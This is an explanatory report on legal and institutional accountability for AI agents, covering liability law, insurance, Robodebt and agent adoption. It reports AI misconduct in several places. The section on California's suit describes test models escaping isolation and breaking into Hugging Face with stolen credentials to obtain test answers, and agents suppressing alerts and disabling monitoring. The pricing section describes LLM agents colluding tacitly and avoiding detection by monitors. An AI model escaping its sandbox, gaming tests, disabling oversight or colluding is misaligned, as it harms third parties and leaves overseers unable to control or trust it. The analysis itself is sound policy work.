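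### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. A person who suffers harm must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. In judging whether a product is defective, a court considers its ability to keep learning after sale and how people could reasonably be expected to use it.

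The directive also makes cases easier to prove. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the maker refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. This gives makers a reason to keep good logs, which they may need to rebut these presumptions.

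However, the directive covers only harm to people, and only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data that the victim doesn't use professionally. If a personal agent deletes a family's photographs, the family may have a claim. The directive excludes purely financial losses, so a shopper whose agent buys the wrong tennis racket has no claim. It also doesn't cover discrimination or breaches of privacy on their own. The retailer can't claim for its unwanted stock because it is a company.

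Most of the mistakes that purchasing, payment and hiring agents make therefore fall outside the directive. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law for some of them, the AI Liability Directive. It would have made it easier to prove that a careless company's AI had caused harm, such as discrimination. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a company's fault had led to the AI's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Victims of mistakes outside the directive must rely on contracts and national laws.

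### Air Canada and Workday

*Moffatt v Air Canada* arose after the airline's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his trip. In 2024 a small-claims tribunal found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make sure its chatbot was accurate, and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. This was an ordinary negligence ruling, and the tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts. A single award of that size also wouldn't persuade an airline to spend much on checking its chatbot's answers.

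*Mobley v Workday* could have much larger consequences because Workday is a vendor that sells hiring software to more than 11,500 organisations. Job applicants sued it in 2023, alleging that its AI screening discriminated against them. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let them pursue the claim that Workday had acted as the employers' legal agent, meaning on their behalf, which could make Workday itself liable.

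More than 15,000 people have since joined a group claim for age discrimination, and other applicants want to represent people who allege discrimination based on race, sex and disability. In June 2026 Lin ruled that California's discrimination laws could apply to Workday even when neither the applicant nor the job was in the state, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). She also let the applicants argue that the software rejects people for signs of illness or disability, such as gaps in their employment history. Workday denies these claims and says its tools look only at qualifications.

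On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to stop the applicants from suing as a group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the company's arguments. Workday says it is a vendor and made none of the hiring decisions. It argues that each employer chose which features to switch on, so the court would have to examine the employers job by job. It also argues that, for most of the 15,000 people, there is no evidence its AI scored them. Lin will hear the arguments on 9 March 2027.

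Workday also points out that applicants reported the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that hadn't. This is weak evidence, because most applicants for any job are rejected. The relevant comparison is how often the software rejected different groups, but Workday itself notes that the data the applicants obtained from the company didn't include their ages.

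If the applicants win, vendors will have a strong reason to test their software before selling it to thousands of employers. If Lin breaks up the group, most of the 15,000 would have to sue alone, and few could afford the experts they would need. The lawsuit will be four years old before she decides whether they can sue together, and the court has not yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

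### American laws and bills

Some US states have passed laws to stop defendants from blaming AI for harm. A California law in force since January 2026 bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Since 1 October, Connecticut's SB 5 has barred employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*). These laws remove one defence, but victims must still prove their case.

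Two bills introduced in Congress in 2025 would take the law in opposite directions. The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Durbin and Hawley, would let people sue AI developers under federal product liability law, and would make deployers liable if they substantially modified a system or deliberately misused it. Senator Lummis's RISE Act would instead protect developers from some lawsuits over AI tools used by professionals such as doctors and lawyers, if the developers published enough information about how their systems work. Her bill would give professionals more reason to check the AI's work, but developers less reason to improve it. Either bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the new Congress begins in January 2027.

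State attorneys general are testing existing law in the meantime. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June. The claims include negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, and the state wants civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The Florida Attorney General's Office also wants the court to hold Altman personally liable. The suit concerns harm to ChatGPT's users, not purchasing agents, but a ruling on strict liability could matter to anyone who sells AI software.

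### How insurance could make companies careful

An insurer can turn an uncertain future lawsuit into a bill that a company has to pay this year. Suppose the purchasing agent runs out of control once every ten years, and the retailer loses $450,000 in the 45 minutes a manager takes to stop it, or $10,000 if the agent has a spending cap. To cover the expected loss, an insurer would need to charge $45,000 a year without the cap or $1,000 with it, plus its own costs and profit. The retailer could save $44,000 a year on premiums by installing the cap, even if nothing had gone wrong yet.

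Insurers can also refuse to cover companies that lack basic controls. In the nineteenth century, American boiler insurers sent engineers to inspect their customers' boilers. After ransomware losses rose around 2020, many cyber insurers began to require multi-factor authentication. An insurer for AI agents could require spending limits, separate credentials for each agent, and logs that it could inspect after a claim.

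Some evidence suggests that making companies pay for harm can save lives. US employers buy insurance for injuries at work, and larger employers pay more if their workers get hurt more often. The economists Moore and Viscusi estimated in 1989 that deaths at work would have been at least a fifth higher without this system. But insurers had decades of data on workplace injuries, and an injured worker is much easier to notice than a bad supplier contract.

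Like easy rollbacks, insurance can make a company less careful, so insurers usually make customers pay the first part of each loss. If the retailer had to pay the first $50,000, it would still have a reason to prevent all but the smallest accidents.

### What insurers sell and exclude

Insurers disagree about whether they want to cover AI. The German company Munich Re has sold cover for underperforming AI since 2018. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began offering cover through Lloyd's of London for losses from underperforming AI tools. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, combines insurance for AI agents with a safety standard that the agents must meet, which is close to what supporters of insurance hope for.

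Insurance based on an AI system's performance may not cover mistakes made while the system performs as expected. If a chatbot gives correct answers 95% of the time when the insurer first tests it and 85% later, a policy may pay for the extra mistakes. If accuracy stays at 95%, the policy may pay nothing for the 5% of answers that are wrong, even if one of them is very expensive.

Other insurers have moved to exclude AI from their policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026, and W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader "absolute" exclusion for several kinds of business policy. Many older policies don't mention AI, so a company may not know whether it is covered until it makes a claim.

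Insurers are cautious partly because they have little data. Car insurers can use millions of past accidents to set their prices, but few companies have made claims for mistakes by AI agents. Past claims are also a poor guide to future ones if vendors replace the model every few months. An insurer that can't tell a careful deployer from a careless one has to charge both about the same, which removes the reward for being careful.

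Correlated losses are harder to insure. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 retailers, each with a 1% chance of losing $450,000 in a year. If their accidents are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year, or $4.5 million, with little variation. If all 1,000 use the same model and would fail together, the average is the same, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $450 million in the other. More data wouldn't solve this, and adding customers who use the same model would increase the loss in the bad year.

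In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated that large American companies lost $5.4 billion and that their insurance would cover only 10% to 20% of it. AI agents that share a model could fail together in a similar way, though an insurer can reduce its risk by limiting how many of its customers depend on one vendor.

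Catalini and colleagues expect some companies to sell "Liability-as-a-Service", in which the seller of an AI agent also guarantees the result and pays if it is wrong. This could work well, because the seller would have a direct reason to check the work. But only companies with a lot of capital can credibly promise to cover very large losses, and those with the most customers will have the most data on what goes wrong. So a few underwriters could decide which agents a business can afford to use, much as the card networks may decide which agents can shop. A government could promise to cover the largest losses, as the US did for terrorism insurance after 2001, but taxpayers would be paying for harm that companies could have prevented.

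### California's suit against OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. The tests were supposed to run in isolation, but the models reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI has acknowledged that the models used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. Hugging Face concluded that the models were trying to get the answers to the test, and found that they had accessed five customer datasets, as Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports.

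California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face over about two and a half days, and that OpenAI had ignored or missed signs of their escape in the weeks before. It also alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards during testing even though it knew its models could behave destructively, while telling the public that it tested them under strict control. According to the state, OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

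The state's most important allegation for accountability is that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The state also alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all of them and answered subpoenas largely with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. None of this has been proved. The two totals may be based on different definitions, since a company could reasonably count a brief escape inside its own network differently from an attack on someone outside the company.

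OpenAI objects that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes a statement in which the company says it has published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the affected organisations, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the attorney general. The quoted statement doesn't address the figures of 80 and 27. By early December, news outlets had reported neither a formal answer from OpenAI nor a ruling on the allegations.

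OpenAI itself may not know the full number of incidents. Boone (2026) notes in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the attorney general cited OpenAI's own October report that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. If agents can switch off the monitoring, some incidents may be missing from the records.

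The case shows that identification alone is not enough for a regulator. Everyone agrees that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI has the money to pay. But the state says it lacks the information it needs to judge whether OpenAI was careless. California's 2025 law on advanced AI requires large developers to report some safety incidents to the state, but it covers loss of control only when it causes death or injury. An attack that exposes a company's data may not qualify. A broader duty to report would have spared the state some of this argument.

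The possible penalties are hard to estimate because California's courts can count violations in different ways. The state wants $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. But in a case about Johnson & Johnson's marketing of pelvic mesh, California's courts counted misleading communications and arrived at penalties of $302 million. The state also wants OpenAI to surrender profits from the alleged violations and change its practices. A court order to change how it tests models could cost far more than the penalties.

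The state's other claim, public nuisance, has traditionally covered things like pollution and blocked roads. California courts have stretched it to make paint companies help pay for removing lead paint from homes. A nuisance claim would suit this kind of harm because the state wouldn't need to find each person OpenAI had put at risk. It is uncertain whether it extends to the testing of software.

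### Should an agent be a legal person?

A company is a legal person, which means it can own property, sign contracts and be sued. Some people want to give AI agents a similar status, and proposals in Argentina and Delaware have revived the idea. Delaware's choices matter well beyond the state because about two-thirds of the largest American companies are incorporated there.

The best argument for giving AI agents legal personality is that victims would always have someone to sue. If five companies contributed to an agent and each blames the others, a harmed supplier could claim against the agent's own assets or insurance without first working out who was at fault. Legal personality might also settle whether an agent's contracts are valid. The European Parliament suggested in 2017 that the EU consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they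 cause. More than 150 experts opposed this in an open letter, and by 2020 Parliament had concluded that AI systems didn't need legal personality.

The main objection to making AI agents legal persons is that owners could use that status to avoid paying for harm. A retailer could set up its purchasing agent as a separate legal person with $5,000 in the bank. If the agent then owed suppliers $150,000, they could collect only $5,000, and the retailer could start again with a new agent. Ordinary companies create the same problem, but they have human directors whom a court can fine, ban or imprison.

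Lawmakers could require each agent to hold enough money or insurance to cover the harm it might cause. That would answer much of the objection, but lawmakers could require the same of the agent's owner without making the agent a person. The registry that Blycha and colleagues propose would treat agents as legal objects, not persons. Utah and Idaho have gone further and banned legal personhood for AI. A ban may leave a loophole, since the law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that American company law already lets people set up a limited liability company that software controls in practice.

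### Harm that nobody pays for

A company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a start-up with $2 million in assets runs an agent that has a 1% chance each year of causing $50 million of harm. The expected harm is $500,000 a year, so a $100,000 safeguard that removed the risk would be worth buying. But the start-up can lose at most $2 million, and 1% of that is $20,000, so it saves money by going without the safeguard. Stricter liability doesn't change this, because the start-up would go bankrupt either way. Compulsory insurance could change it, if an insurer were willing to sell the policy. Otherwise, businesses could refuse to deal with agents whose owners can't show that they could pay for the harm.

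Some losses are too small for any one person to sue over, even when they add up to a large sum. An agent that overcharges 100,000 customers by $40 each takes $4 million. The customers can sue as a group if the court allows it and their contracts don't rule it out. In Australia, a government scheme known as Robodebt used automated income averaging to demand about A$1.7 billion from some 433,000 people, with no legal right to the money. A group claim won them refunds and compensation, but only after the scheme had run for years. These victims at least knew about the debts, because they had received letters demanding payment.

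One possible reason few job applicants have sued over AI hiring tools, according to Claims Journal, is that they may never find out that software rejected them. An applicant who does find out still has to show that they would have done better with a fair system. If only one victim in four can prove a case, the company expects to pay for a quarter of the harm and has little reason to check for the rest. Courts could correct this by making the company pay four times the damages in each successful case. But they would need to know how many victims had not come forward, which may be impossible if nobody recorded the harm.

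## Which harms get through when every agent is identified and logged?

If every AI agent had a verified owner and a complete, accurate log, victims could find out who was responsible, but some serious harms would continue. An owner may keep running a system after lawyers have warned that it is unlawful, as the Australian government did with its Robodebt scheme. Pricing agents at different companies can keep prices high without any agreement. Many firms that rely on one model can make the same mistake while each firm's log looks normal. Companies can also cause harm that no law forbids, for example by suddenly replacing staff with agents.

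### How Robodebt calculated debts

From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government used an automated scheme called Robodebt to recover supposed welfare overpayments. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes an official finding that the scheme was an extremely rigid system of business rules. Although it was not an AI model, it shows what identity and records can achieve by themselves, because everyone knew that the Department of Human Services ran it and the government had plenty of documents about it.

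The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, published its report in July 2023. Its overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), explains the scheme's method, income averaging. The law based benefits on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office's data showed only what an employer had paid over a longer period, often a whole year. If the person didn't explain a mismatch with the income they had reported, the system divided the employer's total evenly across the fortnights.

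Suppose a student earned $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other 13 fortnights. Averaging her $13,000 over all 26 fortnights would make it appear that she earned $500 in each fortnight on benefits, when she actually earned nothing. If benefits fell by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $300 a fortnight (these figures are invented), the system would calculate an overpayment of $100 a fortnight, or $1,300 in total. A 10% penalty would bring the debt to $1,430, although she owed nothing.

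Before Robodebt, a mismatch only prompted an official to check the file and, if necessary, ask the employer for details. Officials reviewed about 20,000 files a year. From September 2016, the department sent 20,000 notices a week, and recipients had to disprove the debts themselves. Some needed payslips from five years earlier, though the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. Staff left the compliance division's phone number off the letters to make people respond online. By late January 2017, the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those it had put through the online system.

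The Australian government unlawfully demanded at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). The court also noted many documented deaths connected to the debts.

### Five years of warnings

Government lawyers raised doubts about averaging before the scheme began. The Commission's overview describes these warnings and what officials did about them:

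| When | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers at the Department of Social Services said averaging might not be consistent with the law | The proposal to Cabinet didn't mention averaging and said no new law was necessary |
| December 2016 to January 2017 | News reports described demonstrably wrong debts, and the national body for welfare groups wrote to the minister | Ministers defended the scheme and attacked its critics in the media |
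| While the scheme ran | Tribunal members cancelled debts because averaging couldn't prove them | The department corrected those cases and kept averaging |
| August 2018 | An outside law firm's draft advice said averaging was not permissible | Officials neither had the advice finalised nor acted on it |
| March 2019 | Government solicitors said one claimant's debt had no legal basis | The department recalculated her debt, hoping to end her court case, and sought more advice |
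| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, said averaging alone couldn't establish a debt | The government settled another court case and stopped the practice on 19 November |

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, an outside investigator who examines how departments treat the public, also had the main evidence. The Ombudsman obtained both the 2014 warning and a 2017 opinion that allowed averaging as a last resort. Officials explained the contradiction with a false account of how the scheme had changed. In April 2017, the Ombudsman reported that the system raised accurate debts based on the available information, but did not address whether the law allowed averaging. Ministers then cited the report as proof that the scheme was lawful.

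### Who could have stopped it?

When the retailer's purchasing agent orders the wrong goods, the retailer loses money and wants the orders to stop. Robodebt's mistakes instead brought the government money. The government expected the wider package of welfare measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt. Ministers and senior officials could have stopped the scheme, but they would have had to give up those savings and admit a mistake.

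The people with more reason to object had less power. The notices didn't explain to recipients how the department had calculated their debts. A tribunal member could cancel one person's debt but not the scheme, and the tribunal didn't publish these first-level decisions, so other recipients might never hear of them. The Ombudsman could investigate and recommend changes but not order the department to stop. No one in Robodebt had both the power and the motive to act on what the records already showed. The government changed course only when recipients went to the Federal Court, which could rule on the method itself.

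The scheme ran for more than four years. The Commission thought its unfairness and probable illegality had become apparent in early 2017, nearly three years before it ended. Repayment has taken much longer. In 2020 the government cancelled the unpaid debts and announced refunds, which came to A$746 million for about 381,000 people. A class action settlement in 2021 added A$112 million. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved another settlement of up to A$548.5 million, including A$475 million in compensation. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says the administrator expects to start paying individually assessed claims in mid-2028, 13 years after the scheme began.

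Records did eventually help the victims. The Royal Commission obtained more than 958,000 government documents, and the evidence it made public supported a new allegation that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or been recklessly indifferent, which led to the second settlement. But many of the documents had not been available to the claimants in 2021, and it took an inquiry with legal powers to get them.

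The Royal Commission recommended that the government consider giving a new or existing body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions. It also wanted departments to release their business rules for independent scrutiny and the tribunal to publish significant decisions. These changes would make a similar scheme harder to hide. However, the Commission mentioned only monitoring and auditing powers for the body, so it might find an unlawful scheme and still have to persuade a minister to end it.

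Blycha and colleagues cite Robodebt as an example of large-scale automated harm without adequate legal control. Their proposed system would check each action against the law as it happened. Whether that would have stopped Robodebt depends on who wrote the check. The department had a lawyer's opinion in favour of income averaging, and software based on that opinion would have approved every debt.

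### High prices without an agreement

Competition law generally forbids sellers from agreeing to fix prices. It is much less clear that a seller breaks the law by watching its rivals' prices and deciding that a price cut would only start a price war. Economists call this tacit collusion, and pricing agents may be good at it.

Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that simple learning programs could learn to charge more than competitive prices in repeated simulated markets, as *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) recounts. Fish and colleagues got a similar result with GPT-4 in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024). They told each agent to maximise its long-run profit and did not mention cooperation.

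*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) tested newer models in markets of four sellers over 200 rounds. The agents couldn't communicate, but each could see all four prices from the last 20 rounds. Each item cost 1.00 to make. Ordinary competition would lead to a price of about 1.33, while a cartel would charge about 2.05. At the cartel price each seller earns 0.20 a round, but if one cuts its price to 1.50, it earns 0.34 and each rival earns 0.08, so every seller has an incentive to cut.

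When all four sellers used the same model, some kept prices high anyway:

| Model behind all four sellers | Share of a cartel's extra profit they earned |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 72% |
| DeepSeek Flash | 24% |
| GPT-5 nano | None |

The GPT sellers didn't compete either. Their prices drifted so far above the cartel price that they lost too many customers to benefit.

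Lee found that mixing different models did not by itself reduce collusion. The evidence isn't settled, since *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) cites work by Keppo and colleagues in which agents colluded less when they differed. In Lee's mixed markets, Gemini tended to raise the price, while DeepSeek earned the largest share of the extra profit. An investigator looking for the seller that raised prices would pick out Gemini. DeepSeek's log would show it charging slightly less than Gemini, which looks like competition.

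The simulation used each company's cheapest models, with reasoning set to the minimum, and allowed no new sellers to enter the market, so the percentages don't predict what will happen in real shops. There is some evidence from real markets, though it concerns older software. Lee cites research by Assad and colleagues on German petrol stations, where profit margins rose after both competitors in a local market adopted pricing software, but not when only one did.

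How a company sets up its agent can matter as much as which model it uses. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) ran markets in which two sellers offered identical goods and customers bought from the cheaper one. In one setup, the agents saw the full history of both sellers' prices and chose a new price every round. Consumers kept 15% of the surplus, the difference between what the goods are worth to buyers and what they cost to make. In another setup, the agents saw only summaries of their own results and updated their pricing every 25 or 50 rounds, and consumers kept 95%. The setups differed in several ways, but further tests suggested that the information the agents received mattered most.

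An auditor who examined only the model and its instructions could therefore miss the cause of the high prices. Bichler and colleagues want logs to include the market data the agent saw, its memory, the price it recommended and any human overrides. They also say regulators need the prices of individual transactions over time. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* also cites a study in which monitoring agents' stated reasoning missed collusion, so logging that reasoning may help less than one would hope.

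### Penalties tied to the market record

A regulator could respond to what the agents do even without proof of an agreement. In January, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Institutional AI*, using a simulated Cournot market, where companies choose how much to produce and the total determines the price. Two companies could each make two products. They could collude by dividing the market, each concentrating on one product and leaving the other to its rival.

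The study compared three sets of rules. The first had no restrictions. The second added a written ban on collusion to the agents' instructions. Under the third, a program checked public market data for signs of collusion, such as one company dominating a product, and issued warnings, then fines, then suspensions. It recorded each step in a log that nobody could rewrite, and companies that resumed competing could regain good standing. The researchers ran each version 90 times, using three models and every pairing of them, and scored collusion from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe).

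| Rules | Average score | Runs with severe collusion |
|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 3.1 | 50% |
| Written ban | 3.0 | 44% |
| Automatic penalties | 1.8 | 5.6% |

The written ban made no reliable difference, and GPT-5 Mini's average score was higher with the ban than without it. The penalties lowered the average score for every model and pairing.

The researchers explain the result with a condition for when penalties should deter collusion:

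p × S ≥ Δπ

Here p is the chance that the evidence triggers a penalty, S is the size of the penalty and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding. If dividing the market earns a company an extra $1,000 a round and it has a 40% chance of a penalty, the penalty must be at least $2,500 to offset that gain on average. If there is no penalty, S is zero and collusion remains profitable even with a perfect log.

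The program still had to act against the agents in 81 of the 90 runs. It looked for much the same patterns that the researchers used to score collusion, so an agent could have improved its score by avoiding those patterns without competing harder. Total profits fell by 16%, but fines account for part of the drop, so it isn't clear how much customers would have gained. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents might learn to stay just under the thresholds, and that two companies don't represent a real market well.

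A real competition authority would also find this harder. The program had access to every company's output and could fine them at once. An authority would need a legal right to the data, and a law that let it penalise the pattern without proving an agreement.

### When many firms make the same mistake

Reid and colleagues warn that some failures arise between organisations, beyond the reach of any single organisation's controls. In a correlated failure, for example, many firms rely on the same model and it makes the same error for all of them.

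Suppose five employers each use software that wrongly rejects 20% of qualified applicants. If the five systems make their mistakes independently, a qualified applicant who applies to all five has about a 1 in 3,000 chance of being rejected by all of them (0.2 to the power 5). If all five use the same model and it gives the applicant the same result each time, the chance is 1 in 5. The error rate in each employer's log is 20% in both cases, so no employer could tell from its own records that some qualified applicants were rejected by all five.

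A shared error can also look like ordinary variation. Suppose 1,000 retailers each order about 100 heaters a month, and a typical retailer's order varies by 10 either way. If these variations are independent, they mostly cancel out, and the total of 100,000 typically varies by only about 316 (10 times the square root of 1,000). Now suppose all the retailers' agents use the same model, which misinterprets a weather forecast, and each orders 10 extra heaters. No retailer would notice anything unusual, but the manufacturer would receive orders for 10,000 heaters that nobody needs.

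Someone who could see all the orders together would notice the increase at once, since it is more than 30 times the usual variation. The manufacturer, the company that supplies the model, or a regulator with access to pooled records might be able to see this. The retailers' agents all stayed within their mandates, so a search for one that broke a rule would find nothing.

Identity records could help a regulator spot the risk earlier. The agent profile that Hadfield and colleagues propose would list each agent's underlying model, so the regulator could count how many companies depended on the same one. Asking some of those companies to switch models would help only partly, because models from different developers often make the same mistakes, as Kim and colleagues found. The examples here are invented, and it is still unclear how often business agents fail together.

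### Harm that breaks no rule

Suppose the purchasing agent works perfectly and the retailer dismisses its 40 human buyers in a week. The log would contain thousands of correct, authorised orders, and the agent's ID would identify a retailer that openly admits the dismissals. US federal law requires large employers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, but generally not when fewer than 50 people at one site lose their jobs. If 1,000 retailers did the same in one month, 40,000 people could lose their jobs without any retailer having to give notice.

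Defenders reply that these guardrails were never meant to deal with such harms, which Chan and colleagues leave to economic policy. Reid and colleagues try to identify which risks no existing organisation is in a position to control, so that governments can decide whether to step in, but they don't recommend policies either. Nobody expects a company's accounts to prevent a lawful layoff, and it would be unfair to call an audit trail a failure for not preventing one.

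Blycha and colleagues go further, arguing that broad economic instability is likely if governments adopt legal controls of this kind more slowly than companies deploy agents. A registry could reduce disputes over who is responsible for an agent, but it wouldn't make a company keep workers it no longer needed.

The defenders also argue that records make these harms easier to detect. The payroll data behind Brynjolfsson and colleagues' findings on young workers can't show whether agents took over their work. Agents' records could show which tasks had moved from people to software, and when. Companies have little reason to volunteer that information, so a government would probably have to require it.

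A public log of every sale might help sellers collude, because agents in Bichler and colleagues' experiments kept their prices higher when they could see a rival's past prices. Giving the records only to a regulator would avoid much of that risk. If lawmakers later required companies to give longer notice before replacing staff with agents, the same records would help the regulator find companies that had ignored the rule.

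## Are the guardrails being built as fast as agents are deployed?

Some guardrails are being built as fast as agents are deployed. Visa published a way to identify shopping agents about nine months before it announced live agent payments across Europe. But the EU will apply its duties for high-risk AI more than six and a half years after proposing them. Agents still do very little of the world's buying, and placed about one in 6,150 Black Friday orders in 2026. However, their orders are growing so quickly that people who accept the same figures disagree about whether institutions have time to adapt.

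### Three speeds of deployment

The speed of AI can mean how quickly the best systems improve, how many people and firms use them, or how much work agents do without review. Guardrails outside the model mainly have to keep up with the unreviewed work, which is also the hardest of the three to measure.

AI capability has grown fastest. Murray cites figures showing that AI coding tools solved 4.4% of the problems in SWE-bench, a test based on real software faults, and 71.7% a year later. Hadfield and colleagues say that the speed at which agents can learn certain skills has been doubling every three months. But a better model doesn't affect a supplier or a bank until someone uses it, and in early October 2026 only about a quarter of American businesses told the Census Bureau that they had used AI in the previous two weeks.

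The Census Bureau's survey, the best regular measure of AI adoption by firms, asks whether a business has used AI in any of its functions during the past two weeks. The share answering yes rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Lichtenberg (2026) reports a newer figure of 25.0% in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. AI use is more common among large firms. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, Willison (2026) calculated from the Bureau's data that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI by October, up from about 30% in February.

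Older figures from the same survey look much lower because the Bureau used to ask only about AI in producing goods or services. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) gives 3.7% for September 2023 and about 10% for late 2025 on that question. If the two series are joined, AI use appears to nearly double within weeks, mainly because the wording changed. The Bureau reworded the question again in October 2026 to ask about "Super Intelligence or SI", so the newest readings may not be strictly comparable either.

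Respondents to this survey can answer yes whether one employee tidied up an email with a chatbot or a thousand agents placed orders all week. Surveys that ask how much people use AI suggest that light use is common. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia, and found that 69% of firms used AI but that the executives' own use averaged 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten executives reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

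Consumers can move faster than firms because they don't need anyone's approval. Meta launched Muse, an app whose agent can shop for its user, in the United States on 8 September 2026. Americans downloaded it an estimated 10.2 million times within 40 days (EconoTimes, *Meta’s Muse Reaches Estimated 10.2 Million U.S. Downloads*, 2026), and only 11 other apps have ever reached 10 million that quickly. By the end of November it had passed 20 million downloads (Faisal, *Meta's Muse Won Black Friday*, 2026). These figures overstate continued use, since only 30% of Muse's American users were still using it after seven days. Meta was also spending an estimated 39% of its advertising budget on the app in October.

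### What agents do on their own

Web traffic comes closer to measuring what agents do, but the most quoted figure is misleading. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for millions of websites, found that bots made 57.5% of webpage requests in June 2026, according to Fortune (2026). The French company Thales says bots overtook humans in 2023, and no company can see the whole web. Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) describes agents as the fastest-growing part of automated traffic. Cloudflare also sells website owners tools for admitting, blocking and charging bots.

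Most of these bots are not buying anything. According to Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day, one year on*, 52% of the requests from crawlers it could classify were collecting text to train AI models. Agents that carry out tasks in a browser made up only 1.7% of AI-driven traffic in 2025, according to data from the security company HUMAN summarised in *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web*. But The Next Web's *Dead internet theory becomes measurable fact as AI agents flood the web* reports that agents that click, fill in forms and make transactions grew by nearly 8,000% in a year, or about 80-fold.

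Completed orders are better evidence still, because someone has paid for them. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026) counts orders that an agent completes on a shopper's behalf, from finding the product to paying for it. Forter sells fraud prevention, and its data covers only its own customers. Between 26 and 30 November, agent orders were 197 times the level of the 2025 peak season. The average agent order was $218, compared with $98 for direct purchases. Faisal quotes an earlier figure of 115 times from the same week, so the multiple changes a lot from day to day.

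Agent purchases grew from a tiny base. *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026) reports that most shoppers used AI to choose what to buy, but agents placed only about one order in 6,150. Much of the growth came from one app, Muse, which placed 53% of the agent orders in Forter's data for Black Friday week. That could be a burst of curiosity about a heavily advertised product. It also means that one company's launch can change the volume of agent purchases before a standards committee has time to meet.

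To go from one order in 6,150 to one in ten, agents' share would have to grow 615-fold, which takes a little over nine doublings. When that happens depends almost entirely on the doubling time:

| Agents' share of orders doubles every | Agents place one order in ten by about |
|---|---|
| 7 weeks (roughly Forter's growth over the past year) | February 2028 |
| 3 months | March 2029 |
| 6 months | July 2031 |
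| 12 months | March 2036 |

If a legislature proposed a law on purchasing agents today and took as long as the EU is taking over high-risk AI, the law would apply from about July 2033. That would be nearly three years before the share reached one in ten if it doubled yearly, but at least two years after if it doubled every six months or faster. One in ten is an arbitrary mark, and growth from a small base nearly always slows. Still, much of the disagreement about whether institutions can keep up is about which row of this table is right.

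None of these figures shows how many actions nobody reviewed. A shopper may have approved an order on a final screen, and a programmer may have read an agent's code afterwards. The clearest sign of less review is in software, where Anthropic has made automatic checks the default in Claude Code and removed most requests for human approval.

### From proposal to enforcement

To protect anyone, a proposed guardrail needs a finished rule or specification, then organisations that use it, then some consequence for those that don't.

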